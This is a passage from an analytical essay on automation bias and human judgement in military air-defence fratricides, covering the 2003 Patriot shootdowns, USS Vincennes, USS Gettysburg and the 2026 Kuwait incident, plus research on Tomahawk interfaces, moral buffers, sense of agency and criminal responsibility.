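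The accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command said operators mistook an aircraft for a missile. According to Hawley, radar interference had created a track where there was no missile, and the interceptor's seeker, searching for one, found White's aircraft. Ding adds that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. He draws partly on Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who called his own 2004 analysis an informed guess.

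If interference was the cause, the second battery's report was much weaker evidence than independent confirmation, which is how the operators apparently treated it. Suppose each radar shows a false missile once in 100 comparable situations. Both will be wrong together once in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but could be wrong together almost once in 100 if the same interference affects both.

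The two accounts also imply different human errors. In Central Command's version, the command centre made a commission error by ordering an attack based on a wrong identification. In Hawley's version, the director had also accepted the false track as real, but the immediate cause of the launch was confusion about the machine's mode. The standby arrangement had allowed him to withhold consent, and he unknowingly gave up that chance.

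Operators could also abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board decided that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile and recommended a reprimand. Hawley attributes that judgement to hindsight bias, since the board already knew there was no ballistic missile. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Which failures mattered

Judging by the British board's findings, a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement of the Tornado. Criteria limited to Iraq's known weapons might have prevented the wrong label, and a longer wait would probably have corrected it. A fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Stricter firing rules could have required more than a label and an unanswered query. The crew's judgement was the last of several safeguards and came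 into play only after the others had failed.

The F/A-18 case was different because a missing IFF reply would have given the operators little information. A real ballistic missile would not have replied either. The batteries and the command centre exchanged reports, but these strengthened their shared mistake. Better links would have helped mainly if they had carried data from sensors that did not share the fault, such as those on a radar aircraft. The Defense Science Board found that American forces lacked the links and the software to match tracks from different systems.

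The weakness of the IFF system and the mislabelling were both known problems. Mode 4 had performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a robust repair. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. Hawley reports that developers did not fully correct this fault and that information about it did not reach operator training, so the Army taught its crews to trust the system despite the test results.

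### How monitoring and drills produced uncritical trust

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air-defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train.

They traced the problem to the designers, who had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators. Nobody had properly tested whether people could do what remained. The operators' main job was to watch the computer and step in when it was wrong, which Hawley argues people do badly. Their attention drifts during a quiet shift, so when an alarm comes they must work out what is happening before they can judge whether the computer is right. Over months and years they also lose the skill of controlling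 an engagement themselves, because they rarely practise it.

Training could have made up for some of this, but the Army's board criticised it for emphasising "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". Crews practised fixed sequences, and instructors treated smooth performance as proof that they were ready for combat. The British board found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had been trained to recognise generic threats, with little attention to false alarms. A drill in which every missile symbol stands for a real missile teaches a crew to respond quickly but gives them no practice in deciding not to fire. Hawley describes such crews as brittle in the same way as the software, because both cope well only with situations they have been prepared for.

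Patriot's apparent success in 1991 made matters worse. Hawley writes that the Army afterwards shortened training and put less experienced people in the crews, sometimes in key posts. He concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the rules require human control.

Hawley was not a neutral observer, because he had warned the Army about these dangers in a 1992 paper. By his own account, an investigator told him after the war that the paper had predicted everything that happened. He concedes that specialists like him can predict the kinds of error that automation causes much better than their number or timing. His research explains convincingly why Patriot crews were likely to over-trust the system. It does not measure how much over-trust contributed to either shootdown, because his team had no comparable group of crews with different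 training.

### What the Army changed

The most immediate change came after the F/A-18 was lost, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers approved the specific engagement. Patriot crews launched no more missiles in that campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so the campaign did not show whether the rule would have weakened missile defence. Hawley warns that crews often don't have time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is approaching.

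The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which keeps the launchers ready but makes the system wait for an operator's explicit consent to fire (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). This directly addresses the mode confusion in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown. It would have done less to protect the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had consented to that shot.

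The Army also tried out a battalion-level Fire Coordination Center, similar in concept to the command room on the Navy's Aegis air-defence ships, to give decision-makers more information. Hawley reports that in an early test of this arrangement and updated software, around 2006, simulated fratricides like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". But the crews had not reached the required standard in training, so the test could not show how well the arrangement would work with competent people.

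After the shootdowns, instructors added situations like those of 2003 to training and taught crews to question the computer's identifications. Hawley's team also demonstrated a course built on repeated practice with difficult cases, and reported good results with soldiers from an active Patriot unit. Units could then get the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making With the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a later desktop course for less experienced crews.

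According to Hawley, the total length of training had still not increased much by 2017, and soldiers left their posts before becoming proficient. Similar errors continued in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. Fratricide remains a danger in air defence more widely. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s in March 2026.

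The British reforms relied less on a Patriot crew's judgement. A senior RAF commander recommended that aircrews check their IFF with a control authority after every take-off, and that a cockpit warning cover every kind of transponder failure. Either measure could have alerted the Tornado's crew to the fault, and procedures already existed for returning without a working IFF.

### Whether the crews could have known better

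Ding argues that the decisive failures came from the way the Army buys software. Developers fixed the requirements early and tested the system with users late, when major changes were no longer practical. He thinks more experienced operators could not have reduced the danger much, because the problems with identification friend or foe (IFF) left them too little time and information to overrule the computer. Hawley also puts much of the blame on decisions that designers, testers and commanders had made years earlier.

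The known faults in the software and IFF support this reading, but the British findings count against its strongest form. The board listed crew training as a contributory factor and thought a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. A crew that knew how often such alarms were false, and how long it could safely wait, might have used more of the minute it had. On the public evidence, the Army's over-trust is easier to establish than the crew's, because the Army had test results that contradicted its confidence, while the crew saw a missile symbol, received no IFF reply and had orders that allowed it to fire.

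Researchers could get better evidence by replaying recorded tracks from 2003, mixed with tracks of real missiles, to crews who did not know which were which. Some crews would see the computer's label, and others only the data on speed, height and course. If crews recognised the Tornado as an aircraft without the label but fired on it with the label, automation bias would be a convincing explanation. If even experts could not tell aircraft from missiles, the fault would lie mainly in the display and the sensors. If experts succeeded and recently trained crews failed, training would be the more likely cause. For the F/A-18, console logs and training records might show whether the tactical director could have known that his order would release a missile.

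The public inquiry summaries do not show how often crews saw false missile tracks and held their fire, which would help measure how well crews caught the computer's errors. Riggs (2004), a reporter who spent the war with a Patriot battery, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming threats. If crews faced only two false tracks and fired on both, they caught none of the errors. If they faced 40 and fired on two, they caught as many as 95%, although the computer may have corrected some of the labels before anyone had to decide.

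## Air-defence shootdowns in which operators did not defer to the machine

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers held the aircraft's correct altitude and identification code, but the crew reported the wrong ones. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, by contrast, crews acted on false information from their computers.

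Vincennes carried Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, which combines a long-range radar, computers, operators' consoles and missiles. The system's data tapes survived, so investigators could compare what it had recorded with what the crew remembered seeing and saying.

### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs the seven minutes from take-off to impact. Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iran's air force also used. The airliner climbed steadily inside its assigned corridor and sent only a Mode III identification code, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The crew came to believe it was an F-14 fighter sending a military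 Mode II code, and then that it was descending towards them.

The false identification began with the identification friend or foe (IFF) receiver, which accepted replies only from a set distance that did not change as the selected aircraft moved. An operator selected the airliner's track as it left the runway and did not adjust the distance for almost 90 seconds, so the receiver was still picking up replies from the airport while the airliner flew towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions carried radio signals unusually far that day, and the receiver probably caught a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The reply contained a Mode II code that matched one Iranian F-14s had used. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen. Aegis's central computers never linked a Mode II code to the airliner.

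The error about altitude is harder to explain.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the Aegis data (feet) | Altitude a crew member recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10, at missile launch | 12,950 | 7,800 |
| 8, at impact | 13,500 | 7,000 |

Faulty memory may explain some of this gap. One supervisor remembered 7,800 feet, the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit it. The altitude reports were made over an internal circuit that is not on the inquiry's list of recorded radio circuits, so the evidence for them is mainly testimony. Still, several people remembered hearing that the aircraft was descending, and the captain gave this as one of his reasons for firing.

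### How stress and expectation overrode the data

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. The operator who reported the descent most insistently had accepted the F-14 identification minutes earlier. He used every gap on the circuit to repeat his warnings, and by the end he was reportedly shouting. The officer directing the air defence passed the warnings to the captain without checking the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

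The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and on three of the previous four days they had begun a patrol at 07:00 GMT. The airliner took off at 06:47. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April. Standing orders required ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

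They also had reason to consider that the aircraft might be an airliner. The day's schedule listed ten civilian flights from the airport, at six departure times, and the identification operator had looked at the schedule when the track appeared. Another officer told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain acknowledged the remark, but nobody followed it up.

### Would less trust in the machine have helped?

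Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the ship's command system. A general warning not to trust computers would therefore not have helped this crew, and it might have made things worse by giving them another reason to trust their colleagues' shouted reports over the numbers on their consoles.

However, this was not a clear case of algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, which would mean that the crew overruled a correct identification. But Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the inquiry that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It supplied an altitude, a speed and an IFF code, which people had to interpret. The crew's belief that the aircraft was an F-14 began with a misleading reading from the ship's equipment, which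 they trusted, and they then overlooked better readings.

The display made the better readings hard to use. The four large screens in front of the commanders could not show live altitude, so an operator had to find it among eleven items on a small console readout. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, the operator had to remember an earlier number and compare it with the current one. Meanwhile, the gunfire shook the ship, and a sharp turn had thrown books and equipment to the floor. Crowe recommended showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, and Fogarty asked the Navy to find a way to make the IFF receiver follow the selected aircraft.

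Poor design is only part of the explanation. Between 06:49 and 06:52, the crew's own radio warnings to the airliner gave its altitude as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, all matching Aegis. The operators who gave these warnings could read the altitude under the same pressure. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that a look at the console would have exposed the false report immediately.

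The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives another explanation. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number used by the nearby frigate USS Sides. The captain asked about 4474, which by then belonged to an American jet that really was descending, at about 450 knots. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up of tracks because no second aircraft carried the number 4131, but the confusion could have been over 4474. The inquiry's own timeline shows that 4474 was reused for a friendly aircraft, and that an operator called up that aircraft's data for five seconds, when its speed was 448 knots. Crew members remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots for the airliner, which was flying at about 380. If the captain received a correct answer about the wrong aircraft, much of the blame belongs to a system that changed a track's number during an engagement.

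Over-trust may also have played a part aboard the frigate Sides, whose radar showed the aircraft climbing. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, her captain judged it to be an airliner but did not tell Vincennes, because he assumed that Aegis gave the cruiser a better picture. The inquiry recorded only that he considered the aircraft no threat.

The senior officers disagreed about whether better use of the data would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because even without the errors the captain would have faced an unidentified aircraft approaching from a military airfield and ignoring his warnings. He thought the main problems were the lack of time and a rule that treated unidentified aircraft as probable enemies. The American military was investigating itself, and its inquiry found no culpable conduct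 by the crew.

### USS Gettysburg and the missing friendly signals

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One hit its target after both crew members had ejected. The other passed a plane's length or two behind a second jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* report on the Navy's investigation and describe both equipment faults and operator errors.

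| | Equipment | People |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Failed repeatedly, partly because of software faults that also affected other ships | Did not properly report the failures to their superiors; the crew on watch did not know IFF was down |
| Link 16, a network that shares positions | Degraded for weeks; down for about three hours that evening | Believed it was working |
| Radar | Faulty on the surveillance aircraft overhead | Reduced the ship's own coverage to land a helicopter |
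| Returning aircraft | Missing or unreliable friendly signals | Thought all friendly aircraft had landed |
| Cease-fire | No reported fault | Missed or ignored calls to stop; a watch officer gave no such order for almost five minutes |

A working IFF system would have identified the jets, so the equipment failure was probably necessary for the shootdown. But the crew also read too much into the missing replies. Suppose nine in ten aircraft approaching a carrier are friendly, and hostile ones never send a friendly reply. If IFF misses only 1% of friendly aircraft, an aircraft with no reply has about an 8% chance of being friendly. If a fault makes IFF miss 30%, the chance rises to 73%. A missing reply is therefore good reason for alarm when IFF is reliable, but a crew with faulty IFF should look for other evidence.

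The investigators blamed the "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, which is close to automation complacency. A specific warning that IFF was failing could have helped, unlike the general warning in the Vincennes case. The public accounts do not establish whether a person or a computer first classified the jet as a cruise missile, so it is unclear whether the crew also made a commission error.

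The Navy still held the captain responsible. It found his decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available", partly because he could have understood and allowed for the defects. It also described failures well above him. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from poor equipment and limited proficiency. Almost five minutes passed without a cease-fire order, but the ship fired both missiles within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second shot.

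### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On 1 March 2026 Washington time (2 March in Kuwait), three American F-15Es went down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said the cause was under investigation. The phrase suggested a missile battery, and after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 it was easy to imagine a crew approving a computer's mistake. New Lines Magazine's headline linked the incident to "the peril of AI".

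Later reports gave different explanations. Ryan recounts in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* that unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal a single Kuwaiti fighter might have fired three missiles while responding to drones. In June, Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their low-level raid had confused the Kuwaitis into firing. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, calls the single-fighter account uncorroborated, and the Iranian pilots had an obvious motive to claim credit.

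No official finding on the cause appears to have followed. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service had listed the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses. The listing supports the conclusion that an ally shot them down but does not explain why.

A fighter pilot can also follow a machine too readily, so the later reports do not rule out automation bias. To identify it, investigators would need to know what the pilot's radar and IFF showed, what ground controllers said, and whether the pilot could see the aircraft. If a controller wrongly declared the F-15s hostile, the remedy might be better coordination between allies. If the pilot fired without looking at a correct friendly signal, telling pilots to trust their equipment less would make such errors more likely.

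Official statements made soon after a shootdown can be badly wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first account of the Vincennes case with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had publicly repeated the crew's mistaken account that the airliner was diving and outside its normal corridor, when it was climbing inside it. The same caution applies to the American F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports Central Command's preliminary finding that another American aircraft had targeted it, but the full investigation is still under way.

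### Army and Navy habits

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot and Aegis to examine how much an organisation shapes its operators' trust in automation. The two systems offer much the same choice between human and automatic control of identification and firing. The Army made automatic engagement Patriot's default, but the Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify a track even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. They conclude that Army practice favoured the machine and Navy practice favoured the human, and that both could lead to disaster.

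The contrast between a sceptical Navy and a trusting Army is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The description of the Navy is based on a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown. The manual may reflect lessons from that disaster, so it is weak evidence of what the crew had learned beforehand. It warns that IFF equipment may well be faulty, but also tells crews who are short of time and have received no correct reply to "assume that the contact is an enemy". In a hurried engagement, that instruction could lead a sceptical Navy crew to the same decision as a trusting Army crew.

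The services also used their systems for different tasks. Patriot's main task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, while Vincennes was fighting boats near a busy civilian air route. A few shootdowns, with no count of the times crews correctly held fire, are too little evidence to separate the effects of training from those of the task.

Stronger evidence that organisation mattered comes from within the Navy. Before reaching the Gulf, the captain of Vincennes had moved responsibility for air defence to an officer who also had to report to headquarters by radio. The inquiry found that these combined duties made the officer less able to check the airliner's identity. The arrangement also weakened the post that normally provided a second check. The man in that post had not completed his formal qualification, and the tapes show him pressing buttons repeatedly while his console displayed "select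 weapon".

Gettysburg had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and had not helped plan that day's strikes. This helps explain why the crew lost track of which aircraft were still in the air, but not the IFF software faults, which affected ships with different crews and schedules. According to The War Zone, the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis's deficiencies and begun 15 training initiatives.

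## Tomahawk missile control and the weakening of felt responsibility

The Patriot and Aegis crews believed they were about to be hit. A person redirecting a Tomahawk cruise missile may sit 1,000 miles from the target, so fear is a poor explanation for a hasty approval. In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, which commanders could redirect in flight. The engineer Mary Cummings studied how much its operators should leave to a computer, and whether people who kill using a computer interface still feel responsible for the decision.

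### Choosing a missile to divert

Operators could not redirect the older Tomahawk after launch. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 of the new missiles in one strike and to keep some circling until a target appeared, such as an air-defence launcher that revealed its position by transmitting. An operator would then have minutes to choose which missile to divert, weighing its fuel, its warhead and the importance of the target it would otherwise hit.

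Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, use a ten-level scale of automation to divide this job between the operator and the computer. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 4 it suggests one option. At level 5 it acts on its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes in time, and at level 10 it acts without any input from the person. They gave the computer the step of working out which missiles can reach a target, because that step follows fixed rules. Fixed rules are not enough for picking the best missile, because the operator may know something the software cannot use, such as an intelligence warning that a second target will soon appear.

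In a test of the second step, 64 engineering students used a printed mock-up that listed missiles down the side and targets across the top, and showed how long they had to decide on each possible diversion. Each student solved one problem with this table alone and one with added shaded circles that showed how well each of three candidate missiles suited the new target. Half the students also had intelligence that the software did not use and that made its ranking wrong.

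Students decided faster with the circles (p < 0.001) but not more accurately overall (p = 0.222). Students whose circles were wrong gave more wrong answers than those whose circles were right (p = 0.024).

This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears. The students with wrong circles also had a harder problem, because they had to fit the extra intelligence into their decision. The paper does not compare them with students who had the same extra intelligence but no circles. It also uses a statistical test for paired answers from the same people, although different students apparently got the right and wrong circles. However, students took about as long with wrong circles as with right ones, which suggests that few of them noticed a conflict and stopped to resolve it.

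Cummings and Guerlain left the ranking out of their next prototype, which showed the available missiles and let the operator choose. This was a cautious response to ambiguous results, and it matches later advice from Rovira and colleagues to provide information where recommendations are unreliable. But the students were deciding which missile to send, not whether to attack, so the experiment cannot show how readily an operator would reject a target.

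### How an interface can become a moral buffer

In *Ethical and social issues in the design of weapon control computer interfaces*, Cummings (2003) warned that a "user-friendly" weapon interface might weaken its users' sense of responsibility and let them decide faster, without proper thought. She called this a moral buffer, meaning the psychological distance an interface puts between people and the harm they authorise. Cummings (2006) gives the fullest version of the argument in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*.

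Cummings begins with physical remoteness. She cites the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who reports almost no refusals to fire from long range but a significant number in hand-to-hand combat. She also cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the victim, against 35% when the victim was out of contact. The 70% figure comes from a version in which participants had to press the victim's hand onto a shock plate. When the two only shared a room, 60% refused. Distance still made a large difference, but some of the gap in her figures comes from having to touch the victim.

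The screen adds a different kind of distance by replacing people with symbols. In the Tomahawk mock-up, targets were columns with headings such as "Bridge" and "Factory", and nothing in the table represented anyone who might be there. Cummings objects most to features that make killing resemble a leisure activity. Her main example is a military mission-planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She considers the defence that a friendly picture eases the planner's stress, but answers that making the task seem fun is the wrong way to reduce stress.

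Finally, the user may come to treat the computer as the authority that made the decision. This is more likely when software does a great deal but shows little of its reasoning. Airline pilots in that position ask "What is it doing?", as if the autopilot had a will of its own. Cummings also describes APACHE, a hospital system meant to advise doctors by estimating when further treatment would be futile. If it is usually right and the staff are overworked, a doctor could start to think the computer had decided to switch off life support.

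Cummings based this argument on research on other subjects. She did not test whether the dog, or any other feature, changed what planners felt or did. In the hospital example, she likewise warns that doctors might stop making the decisions but does not report that any did.

### Orders, groups and the sense of agency

The moral buffer is related to the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of moral disengagement, in which people suspend their moral standards to do something they would normally condemn. For instance, they may tell themselves that a superior is responsible or use a mild word for a violent act. Cummings distinguishes the two because a moral buffer works through an object or a procedure. An analyst who has no wish to escape guilt could still feel less involved because of how the software presents the choice.

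Responsibility can also spread across a group until nobody feels much of it. Cummings suggests that the computer may become another member of the group, and that designers should therefore involve as few people as possible in a decision. This advice conflicts with the common instinct to add another approver after a mistake. Skitka's finding that pairs did no better than individuals supports the advice somewhat, at least where both people rely on the same aid.

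Experiments on obedience have measured the feeling of being in control more directly. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020), participants could give another volunteer a painful electric shock in return for money. In one condition they chose freely, and in the other the experimenter told them what to do. Each key press produced a tone after a short delay, and participants estimated the length of the delay. People tend to judge such a delay as shorter when they act voluntarily, so the estimate is an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of causing the results of one's actions.

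| Group | Participants | Sense of agency under orders, compared with free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian students | 39 | Lower (*d* = 0.61) |
| Junior officer cadets, first study | 38 | No significant difference |
| Junior officer cadets, second study | 28 | No significant difference |
| Senior officer cadets | 30 | Lower (*d* = 0.60) |
| Privates | 27 | No significant difference |

The comparison between groups suggests that orders made little difference to junior cadets and privates because their sense of agency was already low, not because they resisted the effect of orders. Even when they chose freely, junior cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians (Cohen's *d* = 0.66), and privates had a weaker sense of agency than senior cadets (*d* = 0.61). Cohen's *d* measures a difference in standard deviations, and 0.6 is a moderate effect.

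Officer training might explain the senior cadets' stronger sense of agency, since it teaches them to answer for their decisions. Caspar and colleagues also checked whether cadets with a weak sense of agency were dropping out, but the junior cadets who stayed had a weaker sense of agency than those who left. The study compared different people at different career stages, so it could not establish that service caused the differences.

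People who give orders are affected too. In *Only giving orders?*, participants who commanded somebody else to act showed a weaker sense of agency than participants who acted freely. In a targeting unit, the commander could similarly feel that the operator carries out the attack, while the operator feels that the commander decided on it.

None of these participants was following a machine. An order also differs from a recommendation, because a soldier can decline a recommendation without disobeying anyone. The difference shrinks if a commander expects staff to approve the software's list, because refusing might then feel like disobedience. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* reports that officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when they did so to spare somebody.

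### Feeling less responsible and checking less

Cummings warned that people feel less responsible when a computer advises them, and that they therefore take less care. Researchers have tested the first claim with machine advice in military settings, but the second is still mostly an inference.

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone operators. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. In the hard cases, an attack might kill civilians, but holding back might endanger allied troops. Participants made decisions with and without an AI's recommendation, and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide. After each decision, they saw an outcome and rated their responsibility from −100 to 100.

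The average rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. The partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the remaining variation the AI accounts for, was 0.25, which is large by the usual conventions. This value reflects the consistency of the drop more than its size, which was about six points, or 3% of the scale. Participants still held themselves largely responsible. The shorter time limit also lowered the average rating, from 73.3 to 70.8.

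Participants attacked in 96% of the clearly justified cases, 60% of the hard ones and 2% of the clearly wrong ones. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the AI or the time limit on these rates, and they did not measure how carefully participants examined the scenarios. The study is therefore good evidence that AI advice slightly lowers stated responsibility, but it provides no evidence that people check less as a result.

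In another experiment by the same group, reported in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets received recommendations from either an aggressive or a conservative AI. The advice did influence their choices in the hard cases, and they reported feeling less responsible with both AIs. They may have followed the AI because they felt less responsible, or felt less responsible because they knew they had followed it. Feeling less responsible may even have been accurate if the AI contributed to the choice.

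In the same experiment, the indirect measure showed a stronger sense of agency in the morally hard cases, while stated responsibility fell. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* similarly reports that an artificial partner lowered people's explicit feeling of control but strengthened their implicit sense of agency. However, *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) summarises an earlier flight-simulator study in which the indirect measure fell as automation increased. The two measures evidently capture different things, so Caspar's results on orders do not by themselves establish the effects of machine advice.

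*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* discusses a weaker sense of agency as a possible reason operators perform worse with automation. The closest evidence is Skitka's after-the-fact survey, in which students who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility had made more errors. Experiments show that the outside pressure of being held accountable can reduce operators' errors, but they do not establish that a weaker private feeling of responsibility causes those errors.

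Some evidence from outside the military suggests that people use AI to ease their consciences. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes a money-sharing game in which players who involved an AI gave significantly less to the other person. Players who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to involve it. Because players chose whether to involve the AI, those who did may already have wanted to keep more money. Keeping more money is a possible motive for shifting responsibility to a machine, but a targeting analyst who misses an error gains no such obvious reward.

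A proper test would give every participant the same recommendations, some of them wrong, and vary only how responsible they felt. The researchers might tell one group that the software's makers would be held responsible for any mistake, and tell another group that its own members would be. They would record which evidence each person opened and how many wrong recommendations each rejected. If participants who felt less responsible rejected at least as many wrong recommendations, the moral buffer would still matter ethically, but it would not explain automation bias.

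### Evidence against a special effect of machines

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, found no significant effect of AI on choices to shoot or hold fire. Participants faced simulated battlefield scenes with or without software that labelled objects on the screen. The scenes were fairly simple, and people felt able to trust their own eyes. Software that only labels what a person can already see may produce little automation bias and little moral buffer. An analyst who depends on a score calculated from thousands of intercepted calls has much less direct evidence to judge by.

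Human advisers can be as influential as machines. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then chose between options that traded soldiers' lives against civilians'. When the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with the robot changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with the human. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again.

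The near-identical rates suggest that these cadets responded to advice in general and did not give special authority to a machine. With groups this small, however, the study could have missed a difference of about 25 percentage points. It also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers just because somebody asked again. Since the dilemma had no correct answer, a cadet who changed answers had not necessarily failed to check the advice.

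Drone crews' experiences are some evidence against the idea that distance numbs people. Crews may work thousands of miles from a target, but they can watch a person for days through a camera and then see the strike and its aftermath. Some have described lasting distress and guilt. What the screen shows may therefore matter more than the distance to the target, which fits Cummings's concern about symbols better than her concern about distance. But crews can suffer over a strike that they barely questioned beforehand, so their distress does not show that they were careful.

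### Who takes the blame

No matter how responsible operators feel at the time, others may blame them afterwards. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

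The Army board that wanted to reprimand the tactical director for the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003 came close to making him a scapegoat. But Central Command overruled the board, and the Vincennes inquiry cleared the ship's crew, so armed forces do not always scapegoat the operator. They may also excuse everyone, which leaves the victims' families with no one to hold to account.

*Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) explains why criminal law makes the second outcome likely. Crimes have a mental element, which is what the accused must have known or intended. Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent to make civilians the object of the attack. An operator who sincerely believes the targets are fighters, because the machine identified them as fighters, lacks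 that intent.

This is a mistake of fact. Under the ICC Statute it must be honest but need not be reasonable, although judges may treat a wildly unreasonable belief as a sign that the accused is lying. Coco uses the example of a drone that identifies a civilian car as a military vehicle and sends its operator a request to fire. The table applies his analysis to four operators who approve, assuming the other elements of the crime are present.

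| What the operator thought | ICC standard: intent and knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the car was civilian | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Realised the machine might be wrong and accepted the risk | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |
| Never doubted the machine, but should have | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| Never doubted the machine and had no reason to | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

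The third operator is the typical case of automation bias. Recklessness, which the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted as sufficient in cases of attacks on civilians, usually requires awareness of a risk, and the bias may prevent that awareness. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed, so the operator's sincere trust is not a complete defence. If the second operator had looked at contrary evidence, he or she is closer to what Jovchevski and colleagues call the strong form of the bias.

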